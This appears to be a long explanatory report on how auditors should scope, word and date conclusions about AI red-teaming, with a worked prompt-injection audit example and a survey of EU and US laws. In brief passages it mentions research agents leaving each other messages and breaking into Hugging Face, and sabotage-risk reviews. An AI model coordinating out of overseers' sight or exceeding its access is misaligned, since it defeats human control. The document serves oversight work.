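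Rules and company policies rarely called for the missing information. Of 21 governance frameworks, eight required or recommended reporting on selection, payment or conflicts of interest. Only two did so for evaluators' access and resources: the EU's rules, including a draft of the Code of Practice, and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio. None of the six developers' policies in the sample did.

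These scores measure what a report disclosed, regardless of how good the testing was. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The scale is coarse, and practice may have improved since the sample ended in February 2025. METR and Redwood Research's 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident is far more open than most of the 20, disclosing its funding, redactions and missing records. Staufer and colleagues warn that fuller reporting takes up busy evaluators' time, and that a completed card can still contain false information. An auditor would have to check the entries against contracts and access logs.

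### Chosen, imposed and unrecognised gaps

Testers leave some gaps deliberately, often for good reasons. The email company might skip speech because its assistant can't process it. OpenAI turned off its production classifiers to see what its models could do without them. A reader can evaluate such a decision if the report gives the reason for it and names the person who made it.

Some gaps are outside the testers' control. A developer may refuse access to a model's reasoning, a supplier may forbid attacks on its servers, and the law may prohibit producing certain material even for a test. In these cases, the report should state what the testers asked for, who refused, and what the testers could not establish as a result.

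A developer can choose to leave a gap in testing that an outside evaluator has to accept. If a company gives outsiders one week, they can accurately report that they ran out of time. The company can't fairly use the same excuse, because it set the release date. "Time constraints prevented further testing" doesn't show who set the limit, but "The company gave us five days, and we had asked for 20" does. An auditor should be especially wary when a developer describes its own decisions as external constraints.

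Some gaps can't be listed in advance because no one has recognised them. Until agents began leaving each other messages, OpenAI's evaluators had little reason to note that they had not tested cooperation between agents on separate tasks. By late May, however, a team inside the company had seen signs of this cooperation, so some employees knew of the gap while the people running the response did not. An auditor can sometimes uncover gaps like this by interviewing engineers, reading incident records and comparing the findings with the scope statement. A gap that nobody in the company has noticed needs a different approach.

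### Looking for what nobody listed

Open-ended testing gives people time to explore a system without a list of harms to look for. It is meant to find surprises such as GPT-4o imitating its users' voices. A report should state how many hours testers spent on this work, what their backgrounds were, and how many findings fell outside the planned categories. Without these details, readers can't tell whether "we also conducted exploratory testing" refers to an afternoon of work or a year.

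The findings can also give a rough idea of how much remains to be found. Suppose open-ended testers record 40 flaws in the email assistant, and eight kinds of flaw appear only once. A standard way to estimate the chance that the next flaw will be of a new kind is to divide the number of kinds seen once by the total number of flaws, which gives 20% here. If every kind had appeared several times, the estimate would be zero, and the same people would probably find few new kinds by searching longer. The estimate applies only to similar searches, so twelve English-speaking security engineers could reach zero and still not know what a Portuguese-speaking fraudster would find.

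Developers have promised very little testing of this sort. Stelling and colleagues checked developers' frameworks for a pre-release process dedicated to discovering unknown risks. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA scored 10% for doing this internally, a score that means a developer barely acknowledges the idea in its framework, and the other nine scored zero. Only Amazon scored above zero for open-ended red teaming by third parties, and only NVIDIA did for having a way to incorporate red-team findings into its models of how harm might occur. Both scored 10%.

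Those ratings cover what companies have committed to in their frameworks, and some companies do more than they promise. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper but received no credit because its framework did not mention the practice. The ratings also predate the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, and the raters disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how much exploration takes place, though they are good evidence that outsiders reading the frameworks could not count on it, since a developer could stop without breaking a commitment.

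Listing assumptions takes less effort as a way to find unrecognised gaps, because it turns what the testers took for granted into claims that other people can check. For ExploitGym, the list might have included "agents on different tasks cannot communicate" and "an agent that cannot solve its task will stop". The message board that the team saw in late May would then have contradicted a written claim. This might not have prevented the break-in, but it would have given the team a clear reason to warn anyone relying on that claim.

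The most valuable assumptions to list are those that would change the conclusion if they were false. Nobody can write down every assumption, and a list of hundreds would be useless. Each entry should include the evidence for the assumption and the event that would make it false. Naming that event would also supply the obsolescence criteria missing from all 20 reports in the *Audit Cards* study. One entry for the email assistant might read: "We assume that the assistant can read only the email in front of it. If it gains access to a mailbox, these results no longer apply." Build 9 already had mailbox access when the company released it, so the results would not have applied to it.

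## How an auditor should word the scope and the conclusion

An auditor who knows what a red team did and left out still has to report the result in a few sentences, which are all that many readers will see. Accountants have the same problem when they report on subjects other than financial accounts, such as whether a company has complied with a law. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets rules for this work, and much of its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) carries over to red teaming.

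### Criteria and evidence

Accountants call this work an assurance engagement. In some engagements, the company makes a claim and the auditor checks it. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's case about Claude Opus 4.6 and then assesses it. In other engagements, the auditor does the measuring, much as an outside red team attacks a model and reports its own findings.

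An audit's criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria lead different auditors to reasonably consistent results. Two competent auditors could read the same logs and agree that "the company made 4,000 attempts", but disagree about whether "the company red-teamed the assistant adequately". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, find no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most capable AI systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has written guidance for outside evaluators, but its *Best Practice* covers automated tests of capability and leaves out red teaming.

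Until a standard exists, an auditor can take criteria from a developer's own commitments or from the EU's Code of Practice, which sets 20 business days for most tests. If suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the IAASB lets the auditor report on that part alone. The IAASB also suggests asking whether the company has more important programmes with worse results that it isn't reporting on, and a developer that commissions an audit of its best red-teaming exercise should expect that question.

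Auditors need enough evidence of good enough quality. Accountants can usually check a sample and ignore small errors, because a few wrong invoices won't meaningfully change the accounts as a whole. This approach works less well for red teaming, because one overlooked attack may matter more than thousands of correctly scored attempts. An auditor can still sample routine conversations, but should examine each serious finding individually.

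### Reasonable and limited assurance

For reasonable assurance, an auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the company's statement is accurate in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is wrong.

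Limited assurance is easy to misread in red teaming because its negative wording sounds like a finding that the system has no flaws, when it may only mean that the auditor read a few documents and saw no problem. The IAASB therefore requires a limited-assurance report to state that its assurance is substantially lower, and normally expects it to describe the work in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report would. It also bars an auditor from switching to limited assurance just because the evidence for a stronger conclusion was unavailable.

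One report can give different levels of assurance for different conclusions. An auditor might give reasonable assurance that a red-teaming exercise took place as described, limited assurance about the company's system for tracking fixes, and no conclusion about safety.

### When evidence is missing

An auditor who can't get enough evidence has a scope limitation. If the possible effects are material but confined to part of the subject, the auditor gives a qualified conclusion, which holds "except for" those effects. If they could affect a substantial proportion of the subject, the auditor gives a disclaimer, which means refusing to express a conclusion. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from Australia's auditing standards board, sets out this choice and separates it from cases where the evidence shows that the claim is wrong. If the claim is wrong in a material and pervasive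 way, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. In financial auditing, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish standard, still requires auditors to modify their opinion when they can't obtain sufficient evidence.

*AS 3105* (2017), a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires an auditor who qualifies an opinion to use the word "except" or "exception", and rejects "subject to" as too weak. The exception must also refer to what the missing evidence might have shown. An auditor could therefore write "Except for any failures that the missing retests would have revealed", which tells readers what could be wrong with the product, but not "Except for the limits on our access to the retest logs", which describes only the auditor's difficulty. The auditor must also describe the scope rather than leave that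 to the client.

A narrow assignment is not necessarily a scope limitation. A company can ask an auditor to report on its balance sheet alone, and the PCAOB allows an unqualified opinion on it if the auditor gets full access to the underlying records. Similarly, if a developer hires an auditor to check only its English-language tests, the auditor can give a clean conclusion about them after seeing all the records. If the developer withholds half the logs, the auditor has a scope limitation. When a client's restrictions significantly limit the work, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

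Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite the PCAOB standard and its international counterpart as precedents, but the disclaimer those standards provide for is milder than an adverse inference, because it leaves open whether the withheld evidence is good or bad. For red teaming, a disclaimer that names the refused material and quotes the company's reason may be fairer than assuming the worst, and it would still be embarrassing enough to discourage refusals.

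### Three sentences an auditor might sign

An auditor could sign any of these sentences about the email assistant:

- "The company ran the tests it says it ran."
- "The tests were adequate for the risk of hidden instructions."
- "The assistant is acceptably safe."

The auditor needs logs, version identifiers, access records and interviews with the testers to sign the sentence about running the tests. This evidence concerns past events and should already exist inside the company, so reasonable assurance is realistic. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends a similar check, where outsiders review whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Even for this relatively modest task, the paper describes identifying reviewers with the right skills as hard.

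An auditor who calls the red teaming adequate needs a threat model and a comparison of the testers' skill, time and tools with the attacker's. The auditor also needs some idea of how often such a team finds the flaws that exist. One way to measure this is to plant flaws before the exercise, perhaps by disabling parts of a filter, and count how many the team finds. If it finds eight of ten, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Since no accepted standard defines an adequate red team, the auditor should print the criteria beside the conclusion so that readers can disagree with them.

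A conclusion that a system is safe requires adequate tests for every serious risk, evidence that the safeguards work in the live product, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Some developers present this material in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. For example, Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and METR (2025) reviewed the argument. Anthropic limited its claim to one kind of risk and specified which future models it would cover. An auditor can check the reasoning and evidence in a safety case, but has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

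### Why people read a claim about testing as a claim about safety

Suppose the auditor writes "the company followed its red-teaming plan". The company shortens this to "independently audited" on its website, and a customer who wants to know whether the assistant is safe concludes that it is. The company has little reason to correct the mistake.

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways it can happen:

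- The auditor examines a company's best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together.
- The company protects its public product well but leaves the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief can run the weights without the product's safeguards.

In each case, a reader can draw a false conclusion from a true finding. A disclaimer on page 40 won't prevent this, because companies tend to quote the sentence that states the conclusion and omit the rest. That sentence should therefore also name the claims the auditor is not making, and the contract could require the company to quote it in full. Under the IAASB's rules, auditors consider before accepting work whether the client intends to attach the auditor's name to the subject inappropriately. If a client refuses to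 quote the whole conclusion, the auditor has reason to worry that it does.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An **assurance level** is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on how much the auditor could see and check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Coverage | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
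|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Prompts and answers from several versions, visible reasoning, filters that auditors can switch off, a few internal documents | Heavy, with most statements taken at face value | One system, over weeks or a few months | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Adds some access to model internals, removal of all safeguards, samples of training logs, decision and incident records, and wider interviews | Moderate: auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather, but assume that nobody is actively deceiving them | One or more systems and some company practices, over at least several months | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
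| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Low: auditors assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | The whole company, over several years | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Very low: the audit should detect deliberate deception | The whole company, continuously | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

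Brundage and colleagues give an example for AAL-1 in which auditors with three weeks of API access report no sign that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditors might report that they had reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. They could detect cherry-picked results and carelessness in the areas they sampled, but could still miss a hidden training run.

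The level describes how much confidence to have in the conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the company. An AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. So a company that advertises "AAL-3" without the conclusion tells its customers nothing about its safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. They acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't count AAL-1 as an audit.

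By their estimate, AAL-2 should now be possible, but the two embedded assessments of 2026 fell well short of its minimum length. METR's researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic, and the team at OpenAI had six days on site. Both assessments included access to internal material that goes beyond AAL-1, so neither fits neatly into a single level. An auditor in this position should report the access, duration and coverage separately, and claim a level only if the work met every part of it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on monitoring and verification technology that was not ready in January, and even the optimistic dates for them have not arrived.

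### When a conclusion should lapse

A financial auditor reports on a period that has ended. Under the IAASB's rules, the auditor has no duty to do further checks after dating the report. This approach works poorly for AI systems because their developers may change them every week.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion state the facts that must remain true for it to hold, called its validity conditions. These might include the model version, the safety settings and how the company delivers the model to users. The auditor would also define which changes are large enough to matter, and any such change would automatically suspend the conclusion or drop it to a lower level until someone reviewed it. The company would warn the auditor of planned changes, automated monitoring would look for others, and an oversight body could show the current status on a public website. Aviation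 has a similar rule, under which organisations must seek an amendment to their approval if they change and no longer meet its terms.

It's hard to decide which changes should invalidate an audit. The company would need a new audit every few days if every edit to the assistant's instructions invalidated the old one, but if only a new model did, it could connect the assistant to a bank account and keep its certificate. Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on the right threshold. Staufer and colleagues suggest that events such as substantial further training, changed components or a new context of use could make an evaluation obsolete.

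The auditor should also set an expiry date for the conclusion, because small changes accumulate. Suppose the company makes one minor change a week, and each has a 2% chance of undermining the conclusion. After six months, there is a 41% chance that at least one has done so, even though no single change would have prompted a new audit. The date should be sooner for things that change quickly. A conclusion about a company's governance might last a year, while one about how its model responds to prompts might last only weeks without monitoring.

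METR already ties its opinions to particular documents. METR (2026) reviewed the versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report dated 11 February and 3 March, listed the differences between its two reviews, and promised another review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. This protects readers when the report changes, but it would not help if the model changed and the report did not, so an audit of a product also needs conditions that cover changes to the product.

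The three sentences about the email assistant expire in different ways. If the company made 4,000 attempts in September, that will always be true, but those attempts can lose their relevance when the company changes the assistant. A conclusion about adequacy can lapse even if the product stays the same, for instance when attackers publish a technique the testers had never heard of. A conclusion about safety can lapse for either reason, and also if the company's monitoring gets worse.

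### What an auditor may withhold

Some findings would help attackers if published. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends withholding dangerous technical content, jailbreak methods, and test questions that would lose their value if developers trained on them. It suggests disclosing different amounts to three audiences. The developer may need every detail to make repairs, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public should get enough to understand and assess the results. An evaluator can describe how the testers created and checked a dangerous set of prompts, with harmless examples if possible, instead of printing the prompts themselves.

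Under this approach, the auditor of the email assistant could withhold the wording of the 38 successful attacks but publish their number, their general type, and how many still work. Deciding whether to disclose limits on the testing itself is harder. In most cases, the auditor should disclose a gap such as the lack of testing in French, if necessary after giving the company a short, fixed period to test it. Disclosure may encourage attackers to try French, but they can discover a weakness there in an afternoon anyway, while a bank in Montreal may have no other way of learning that the company never tested it.

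The auditor should mark each cut in the text and state the type of material removed, the reason, and who asked for the removal. The auditor should also mark conclusions that depend on evidence the public can't see. METR tries to do this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which was based partly on an earlier Anthropic report with five passages missing from the public version.

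Removing one sentence about a failed retest could reverse a report's conclusion, even if removing 50 prompts may not change it. Readers can't judge the effect of redactions from their number, so they need a statement from someone who has seen both versions and is free to object. For each redaction, the auditor could state whether the missing material supports, weakens, or doesn't affect the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair, while the board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove.

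METR's May 2026 report on internal risks at four companies had weaker disclosure rules. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also leave the pilot without public notice. Readers of such a report can't tell whether a missing company never took part or left because it disliked the findings, unless the auditor has to announce every withdrawal.

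### Rewriting the email company's claim

After the invented exercise, the email company could publish this:

> "Our assistant has undergone extensive red teaming by security experts. We fixed over 80% of the issues they found, and an independent audit has confirmed our rigorous approach to safety."

Much of this is defensible, but it would mislead almost anyone who read it. Suppose the auditor asks the company for a statement specific enough to check. The company now states that 12 employees made 4,000 attempts to hijack the assistant in September 2026, recorded 38 failures, and fixed 31 of them. The auditor also learns that the company has overwritten build 8, the version with the fixes. The audit report could then read:

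> **Scope.** We checked the company's record of one red-teaming exercise. Over 15 working days, 12 employees made 4,000 attempts to hijack build 7 of the assistant with instructions hidden in emails. They imitated a scammer who can email a victim but cannot see how the company configured the assistant. They wrote every attack by hand in English, pasted it into a chat window and left the input filter on. They did not test other languages, images, speech, automated attacks or leaks of other emails. We read all 38 recorded failures and a random sample of 300 conversations that the company had scored as harmless. We found no errors in the sample, but nearly 40 failures could remain among the conversations we did not read. The company paid for this audit. **Fixes.** Build 8 contained changes meant to fix 31 of the 38 failures; the other seven have no fix. The company retested 20 of the changes,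 with ten attempts each and no failures. It did not retest the other 11, and we could not because it has overwritten build 8. **Conclusion.** In our opinion, except for any of the 11 untested changes that may not have worked, the company's statement about this exercise is accurate in all material respects. We express no conclusion on whether the testing was adequate or the assistant is safe. **Validity.** The test results apply only to builds 7 and 8, without access to a mailbox. They cease to apply if the company retrains the model, changes the input filter or adds tools, and in any case on 31 March 2027. The company retrained the model and added tools before releasing build 9, so the results do not apply to the assistant that the public uses. **Redactions.** We have withheld only the wording of the 38 successful attacks, because some may still work. The withheld wording does not weaken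 our conclusion.

The revised wording replaces "extensive" with the number of people, days and attempts, because no criterion defines "extensive". It drops "security experts" because three of the 12 testers were customer support staff. It names the attacker the testers imitated so that a reader concerned about a different attacker can see that the exercise doesn't cover it. It also includes a sentence about untested languages and methods, because a reader of the original claim would probably assume that "extensive" testing had included them.

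The auditor's sample matters because an AI grader decided which attacks had succeeded. If the grader missed nearly 40 successful attacks, the attack success rate was almost 2% instead of the recorded 0.95%. Readers can judge how far to trust the count of 38 if the auditor publishes the sample size and the possible error.

This wording replaces "over 80%" with separate counts of retested fixes, untested fixes and open problems. The words after "except for" refer to what might be wrong with the fixes, as the PCAOB's rule requires. A stricter auditor could reasonably disclaim any conclusion on the fixes, because 11 of the 31 is more than a third, which is arguably a substantial proportion. The auditor could still give a separate, unqualified conclusion that the 4,000 attempts took place.

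The report expresses no conclusion on adequacy or safety because the company asked the auditor to check only its statement about the exercise. This is a narrow assignment, like an audit of the balance sheet alone. If the company had stated that it red-teamed the assistant now on sale, the auditor should have given an adverse conclusion, because the record contains no attempts on build 9 and so is evidence against that claim. A disclaimer would have wrongly suggested that the facts were unknown.

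The validity paragraph is the most damaging one for the company because it shows that the results had lapsed before the first customer used the product. The company could fix this at little expense by rerunning the 38 successful attacks ten times each on build 9 (380 attempts), then testing the new mailbox and reply functions. The auditor could check those records and issue a conclusion about the assistant people are actually using, with conditions that are still true on the day of publication.

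## What existing and proposed laws require

Suppose a developer runs benchmarks on a powerful new model and publishes the scores, but never has anyone attack the model. This would break the law in the European Union. In California it would be legal as long as the developer described its testing honestly and had not promised to do more. In Illinois, an auditor could confirm that the developer had complied with state law.

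Existing and proposed laws differ in what they require. Legislators can require a developer to test its model, disclose how it tested, hire an auditor, or let outsiders assess the model. They can also leave testing voluntary and offer companies that do it a defence in court. Many measures combine several of these approaches, so the table lists each measure under its main approach.

| Main duty | Measure | Status in December 2026 | Could a developer release a model that nobody had attacked? |
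|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | No, if the model poses systemic risk |
| Disclose testing | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, unless its own published framework rules this out |
| Disclose testing | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, on similar terms |
| Hire an auditor | Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Yes, on similar terms |
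| Let outsiders assess the model | Massachusetts Senate provision | Lapses unless both chambers agree by 5 January 2027 | Yes, but outsiders would later publish an assessment |
| Let outsiders assess the model | California's AB 1 | Introduced on 7 December 2026 | Only after assessing severe risks |
| Let outsiders assess the model | FRONTIER Act | Revised bill in Congress | Probably, since it sets no binding safety standards |
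| Let outsiders assess the model | MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Only with government approval |
| Let outsiders assess the model | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Only after government evaluators had tested it |
| None, but testing can support a defence | Texas's 2025 AI law | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| None, but testing can support a defence | Colorado's 2024 AI law | Postponed to June 2026, then reopened by legislators | Yes, under the 2024 text |

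### The European duty to test

Of these measures, only the EU's law expressly requires developers to attack their own models. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The testing must aim to find and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society across the EU. The article therefore requires a developer to check whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not whether it tells offensive jokes.

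The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. The developer's revenue makes no difference. If the company behind the email assistant builds it on another firm's model, the duty would normally fall on the other firm. Developers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

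Article 55 leaves most practical questions open. It sets no minimum number of testers or days, and it doesn't require outside testers. An annex to the act calls for a detailed description of the developer's internal or external adversarial testing, and the AI Office can request this description. Officials must keep what they obtain confidential, so a European developer can be legally required to test and still tell the public very little about the results.

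The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice answers some of these questions. Developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard that gives developers who follow it a legal presumption of compliance). A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta had to do this after it declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

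The Code lists red teaming as one example of an evaluation method, alongside question sets, benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A signatory would find it hard to defend reading this list as permission to use benchmarks alone, because the act itself names adversarial testing and a voluntary code can't cancel a duty in legislation.

A developer could more plausibly do the minimum by running a fixed list of old jailbreaks against each new model and calling that adversarial testing, which the act doesn't define. The Commission could object that the evaluation must reflect the state of the art, and that a test that never adapts to the model's defences falls well short of it. But until the Commission or a court rules on a case, developers won't know how much adaptation the law requires.

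The duty also doesn't cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, because the act excludes them from its definition of a general-purpose model. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so Article 55 probably didn't apply to that model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

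### American duties to disclose

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to give the government the results of red-team tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

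Biden's order mainly required companies to report test results. The results were to come from red teaming based on government guidance. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had chosen to run, so a company that had run none would have had little to report.

California's SB 53 also relies on disclosure. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

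The law doesn't prescribe the content of those assessments. When the bill was before the legislature in July 2025, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A developer that runs only benchmarks could therefore comply by disclosing that.

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promises more must do more. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For example, a company whose framework promises two weeks of red teaming before every release can be fined for skipping it. The company may weaken the promise, but it must publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This gives the public some protection against broken promises,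 but also gives cautious companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Even the maximum fine, $1 million, is small for these companies. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in revenue. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in September 2025 that the bill's sponsors had dropped this requirement to address opposition. California therefore requires developers to publish claims about their testing but does not require an independent auditor to check them.

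New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the act with the California and Illinois laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish such frameworks. If that consensus exists, it doesn't extend to requiring any particular test.

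### The audit in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which requires developers to hire an auditor every year. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to *IL SB0315* on the legislation tracker LegiScan. The governor signed it in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The official summary of the law, which LegiScan reproduces, distinguishes evaluations from audits. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that addresses several topics, including third-party evaluations, and update it annually. The developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The annual audit is a separate requirement, with its own rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.

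That audit is a compliance check. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, describes it as geared toward ensuring that AI companies follow their own safety guidelines and make the disclosures the law requires. If a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will attack each model for 20 days, the auditor would look for the contract, the access dates and the testers' report. If the developer promises only to consider outside testing case by case, the auditor would look for evidence that somebody considered it. The auditor could do either check without prompting the model.

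The law provides for civil penalties but gives private citizens no right to sue. It also exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law, so researchers will depend heavily on what developers have to publish about their audits.

The nonbinding White House accord should bring auditors into six companies much earlier, but a company that misses the December deadline breaks no law.

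An audit law also needs rules about who may be an auditor. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. California's AB 1405 (2025) proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. The state's SB 813 (2025) proposed that California approve private bodies to certify AI systems. An early version gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Virginia's HB 797 also deals with outside auditors.

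The two California proposals concern who may check a developer's work and how much weight a favourable result carries. Neither would by itself require a developer to red-team a model. California's legislature began a new session on 7 December, so any bill from the old session that had not become law would have to be reintroduced.

### Massachusetts and the 120-day evaluation

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, would require developers to undergo an audit and a separate evaluation. Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill*, posted on a state senator's website, lists it among the amendments the Senate adopted.

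The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. A third party would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". That may be difficult, because Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for auditing the most capable AI systems.

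The evaluation sets the proposal apart from existing state laws. At least once every 120 days, outsiders would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, considering what the models can do, who might misuse them and how well the safeguards work. Ryan puts the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. The evaluators would also assess whether the models could automate AI research in ways that increase these risks or make them harder to monitor.

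Developers would have to publish their own risk report at least every 180 days. The report would have to describe the main threat models and the risk that remains after safeguards, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. The evaluators would review the report, judge whether its redactions were appropriate, and state whether they disagreed with any of its claims. A developer that had only run benchmarks could publish a risk report, but would struggle to defend it to evaluators who have to judge the rigour of its methods.

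The amendment does not mention red teaming or adversarial testing. Evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, and they could ask questions. They would presumably use that access to attack the models, but they could also write an "independent assessment" without attacking them, by reading the company's test results and interviewing its staff. If legislators want evaluators to attack the models, they should add a sentence requiring it.

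The rule on scope statements has a similar weakness. If a developer divides the work among several evaluators, each must include "a clear and specific statement of the scope of the assessment" in its report. A sole evaluator does not have to include one, and although it must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, readers may still not learn which attacks, languages or versions it left out. The requirement should apply to every report, because one evaluator can leave just as many gaps as several.

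The amendment does not require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so a new model could be on sale for months before evaluators reported on it. If they tested for 20 business days, spent two weeks writing, and took the full 30 days allowed to publish after delivering the report to the developer, the public would read their findings about ten weeks after testing began. The next evaluation would be due less than two months later. Ryan also reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

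The text's independence rules would require several of the disclosures that METR made voluntarily after its work at OpenAI. Evaluators could not depend financially on the developer, and before accepting the work they would have to tell the attorney general who was funding it and what else they had recently done for the company. The developer could still choose its evaluators and, if no other funding existed, pay them at market rates, but it could not make payment depend on the result. It could also require them to work on its premises and could restrict their note-taking, which might make it hard to document a finding in enough detail for others to reproduce.

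The amendment would require a developer's risk report to include models it uses only internally if they are materially more capable than anything it has released. This requirement is broader than the European rule, but a company could avoid it by arguing that an unreleased model was only slightly better, or that running an experiment on a model isn't the same as deploying it.

The two chambers have been negotiating the wider bill since 30 July and had not reached a deal by 3 December. Mendelsohn reports that the House's chief negotiator doubted whether lawmakers would finish all 12 bills in negotiation. The bill lapses if they miss the 5 January deadline. The amendment sets 1 January 2027 as the earliest start for the audits and evaluations, so a last-minute deal could come after that date.

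### California's new proposal

California may soon require more than disclosure. On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. The bill would require developers to assess and address severe threats before they use a model internally or release it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). State-assigned evaluators would oversee large frontier developers, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

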